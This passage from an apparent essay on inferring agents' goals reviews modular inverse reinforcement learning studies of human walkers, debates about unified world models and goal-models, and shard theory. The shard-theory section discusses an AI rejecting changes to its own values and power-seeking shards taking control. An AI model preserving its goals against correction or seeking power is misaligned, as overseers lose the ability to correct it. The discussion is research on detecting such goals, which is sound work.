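where the weights add up to 1. They calculated each task's values in advance, as if it were the only task and had a reward of 1. Assuming that the walker takes higher-valued steps more often, they then looked for the weights that made its actual steps most likely. Each task has 121 states, so the three modules have 363 in total, compared with more than 1.7 million for a joint model.

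With the best version of the method, the typical error in the weights was below 0.15 for almost every combination that Rothkopf and Ballard tried. It was below 0.08 when the walker ignored targets or obstacles, so the method rarely inferred a goal the walker didn't have. But the simulated walker chose its steps by adding up the same three modules. The test therefore shows that the method can recover goals that combine by addition, but not that people's goals combine this way.

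Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, applied an extended method to 25 people walking through a virtual room with 12 targets and 12 obstacles. The instructions were always to follow a path and, in some conditions, to collect targets, avoid obstacles or do both. In the model, each object contributes

value of an object = r × γᵈ

where r is the reward for that kind of object, negative for obstacles, γ is its discount factor, and d is its distance after the step. The researchers estimated r and γ from three of a person's walks and then predicted the directions that the person took in a fourth, which had a new path and arrangement of objects. The table shows the average error. Guessing directions at random would give 90 degrees.

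| Model | Path only | Path, targets and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with estimated rewards | 17.9° | 27.7° |
| Modular, with rewards set by the instructions | 17.7° | 29.8° |
| Not modular | 53.9° | 51.1° |

Most of the improvement came from choosing suitable modules, since estimating the size of each reward made little difference. The non-modular model was at a disadvantage because it had to estimate rewards over a much larger state space from only about 300 steps. It also used a fixed discount factor, but a modular model with a fixed factor of 0.99 had an error of only 31.6 degrees in the hardest condition. The comparison is good evidence that modules help when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that people lack a joint plan.

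The rewards estimated for each goal carried over well between tasks, which is evidence that the goals are separate. Zhang and colleagues estimated the reward for targets from walks where people weren't told to avoid obstacles, and the reward for obstacles from walks where people weren't told to collect targets. After rescaling, these were 0.177 and 0.415, almost the same as the 0.180 and 0.422 estimated when people did both. The fitted model also included some weight on avoiding obstacles when the instructions didn't mention them, and people did leave the path to avoid them. So the method can detect a goal that was not in the instructions, provided the researchers have included a module for it.

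A person who added up these rewards in a single planner might walk in much the same way, so the fit can't show how the brain stores the goals. Rothkopf and Ballard cite more direct evidence from a 2009 experiment in which people made a choice with each hand at the same time and received a separate reward for each choice. A model with separate values for the two hands explained their choices better than a model with joint values, and activity in reward-related brain areas reflected the separate values.

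Neither method would find the goal in the two-room example, because both assume that the reward for one object doesn't depend on the others. With one module per object, neither module's values would help predict the agent's moves. Adding a module for "the objects share a room" would solve the problem, but the researchers would have to think of including it.

### Will advanced agents have one world model and one goal?

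Researchers could guess most of the relevant goals of people walking through a room. Guessing an advanced AI system's goals may be much harder, depending on how the system organises its knowledge and goals. Writers on AI alignment disagree about this, and most of their arguments are theoretical.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* expects advanced agents to have a single world model that is separate from their other parts and has a consistent format. It argues that two complicated systems that work together develop a stable format for exchanging information. The world model has to supply information to the planner and every habit, so all its concepts should follow a common format. The essay's example is an AI system that plays chess against someone while arguing with them. The system could use separate models if the two activities never affected each other. But a heated argument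 might distract the person from the game, so the system has to connect what it knows about both. Once researchers understood the format, they could read the whole model at once, whereas they would have to decipher habits and local goals one by one.

The essay acknowledges that the evidence from existing systems is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. The essay suggests that researchers haven't yet recognised the unified world model, or that one becomes useful only in more capable systems. Either explanation is possible, but both mean that current models can't provide much support for the prediction.

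A reader of the essay objected that the same situation can be divided in many ways, so a world model may contain several rough versions of a concept and leave out others, depending on its training. The author agreed that a system learns only the concepts it can use, but expected these to include fairly concrete ones, such as doing what an instruction means. Another reader pointed out that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. The author replied that the essay doesn't claim otherwise, and that one could use the concepts to direct the agent or build a new one.

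That reply means a readable world model is not enough to detect a goal. In the two-room example, the model would show where both objects are, but not whether the agent wants them together or apart. It would still help by giving researchers a list of things the agent could care about. *Research Agenda* proposes avoiding the problem by building a world model with no agent attached.

One world model also doesn't imply one goal. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* itself predicts that agents will have many simple reactions that all draw on the shared model. *On Goal-Models* suggests that even the world model consists of many partial models, as do the goals, and that these sometimes disagree. In this view, a goal represents how the agent wants the world to be, much as a world model represents how the world is.

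The essay contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which give every possible world a score. It calls utility functions "global but shallow", since they usually score simple features, and goal-models "local but deep". An architect with a detailed idea of a great cathedral can keep bringing a design closer to it without being able to score every other possible building. If an agent worked like this, a search for a scoring rule would fail, and researchers would have to look for the agent's description of something that doesn't exist yet.

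This account has more trouble with distant goals. A student who wants to run a large company has to choose between careers, which seems to require comparing them by some standard. According to the essay, people choose whatever best fits their idea of who they are. When a reader asked what makes one such idea preferable to another, the author replied that the preferable one fits better with earlier ideas, and that these ideas ultimately go back to what the brain rewarded. This explains where the standard might have come from, but the agent still needs some way to compare two careers that both fit.

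Rewards can also belong to particular contexts. In a design called a context agent, each context is a small model with its own states and actions, and the agent enters it with a particular reward. An action in one context can open another with a new reward. For instance, someone cycling to a shop notices that the bicycle light has died and decides to buy batteries. That decision leads back to the context of going to the shop, but with a different aim.

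Part of what such an agent is trying to do lies in the links between contexts. The goal "get groceries" doesn't rule out robbing a neighbour, but in practice it leads to a shopping context in which people pay. A researcher who read only the starting goal would miss that restriction. One objection is that real contexts aren't separate, because quick and slow plans run at the same time and a context is just a group of models that mostly refer to each other. Defenders of the design agree that a looser network would be more powerful and more human-like, but they prefer separate contexts because these make goals easier to describe in terms people understand. That is a good reason to design an agent this way, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce such an agent.

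Learned agents may not separate their goals from their skills at all. *Orthogonality is expensive* refers to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI system could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The essay is about whether a running agent can switch between arbitrary goals. An agent with a separate planner, world model and reward function can, but planning at every step takes a lot of computation. Training often stores the results of planning in a policy or value function instead. Using the stored results takes less computation, but they may work badly for any other reward.

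The agent can save more resources by not learning anything irrelevant to its reward. If a crane network only ever had to clear crates off half the floor, it might not record their colours, and then no edit to its goal could make it sort them by colour.

Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. The author accepted the point and looked for a better name, such as "well factoredness", but this doesn't affect the argument about cost. Another reader made a more serious objection, that large models trained on broad data can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have. The language-model agents in grids could indeed take a new target from the prompt without further training, but their attraction to useless keys suggests that a prompt adds a goal to existing tendencies instead of replacing them.

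### Shard theory

Shard theory is the best-known account of goals as many local influences. CHAI's summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as such influences, or "shards", which grow out of rewarding events. If someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and similar thoughts become more likely in similar company. *Shard Theory*, a reference page about the research programme, applies the same idea to artificial networks. A computation that steers behaviour towards a reward becomes more likely to activate again in similar circumstances. In 2023, the AI safety podcast AXRP asked Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, whether superhuman AI would be ruthlessly coherent or more like a mishmash of desires that different situations activate.

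If this is right, researchers should look for many computations and record what activates each one. A probe trained in one kind of situation might find only the shards that are active there. The definition of a shard doesn't specify where one ends and another begins, so two researchers could count different numbers of goals in the same network.

The main dispute is about what happens when an agent starts to examine and change its own values. Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, had described how training might produce an AI that values diamonds. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares objected that the result would depend heavily on how the AI resolved its internal conflicts. He gave the example of people who couldn't bring themselves to kill thousands of others one by one but might still drop a bomb on them. On reflection, such a person could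 decide to care about distant strangers too, or to care less about everyone. Soares also argued that a person's strongest feeling now may not be the one that survives.

Turner replied that an agent that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce would reject any plan to stop valuing diamonds, because that would produce fewer diamonds. This is persuasive if the diamond shard is active while the agent reflects. But another participant suggested that shards for planning or gaining power would have an advantage, because they are closely tied to the machinery used for reflection. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* raises a similar worry that the shards best at pursuing goals would eventually take control, though it notes that a well-known summary lists this as one of the theory's assumptions.

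Agents may become more unified as they become more capable, because two shards that keep interrupting each other's plans could both do better under a common plan. But a researcher who had identified the shards before they merged would not know what compromise would result, and the final goal might not resemble the goal of the shard that was easiest to find.

### Readable pieces without a complete list

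When a goal is the sum of each crate's separate contribution, splitting the planning makes the goal much easier to find, because a researcher can measure each contribution by moving only that crate. Varied training tasks may also help. In earlier simulations, Rothkopf and Ballard found that modules could learn to estimate their own share of the credit for a combined result, and that practising different combinations of tasks improved this learning.

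It is harder to know when the list is complete. Suppose one local preference becomes active in only one in 10,000 situations. A researcher who ran 10,000 random tests would have a 37% chance of never seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If it responds only to something that never occurs in testing, behavioural tests can't find it. A single scoring rule is harder to locate, but once researchers have found and understood it, they can calculate scores for situations that nobody has tested. This difference matters for safety because researchers often need to show that a system has no dangerous goal, not just identify the goals it usually follows.

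Even with a complete list of an agent's preferences, we would not know how it resolves conflicts between them. Suppose a delivery robot has a preference of strength 3 for speed, 2 for keeping away from people and 2 for saving power. In tests that set speed against just one of the others, it always takes the fast route. It then faces a new case where the fast route both passes people and uses more power. If the robot adds up its preferences, it takes the slow route, by 4 to 3. If it follows the strongest one, it takes the fast route. Testing the preferences two at a time would not distinguish these rules, and with 20 preferences there are over a million combinations that could be active together.

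Researchers can study how an agent arbitrates between preferences by changing several at once, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze mouse's attractions to cheese and the corner. A similar experiment on an agent with dozens of local preferences would have to include cases where several weak preferences oppose a strong one.
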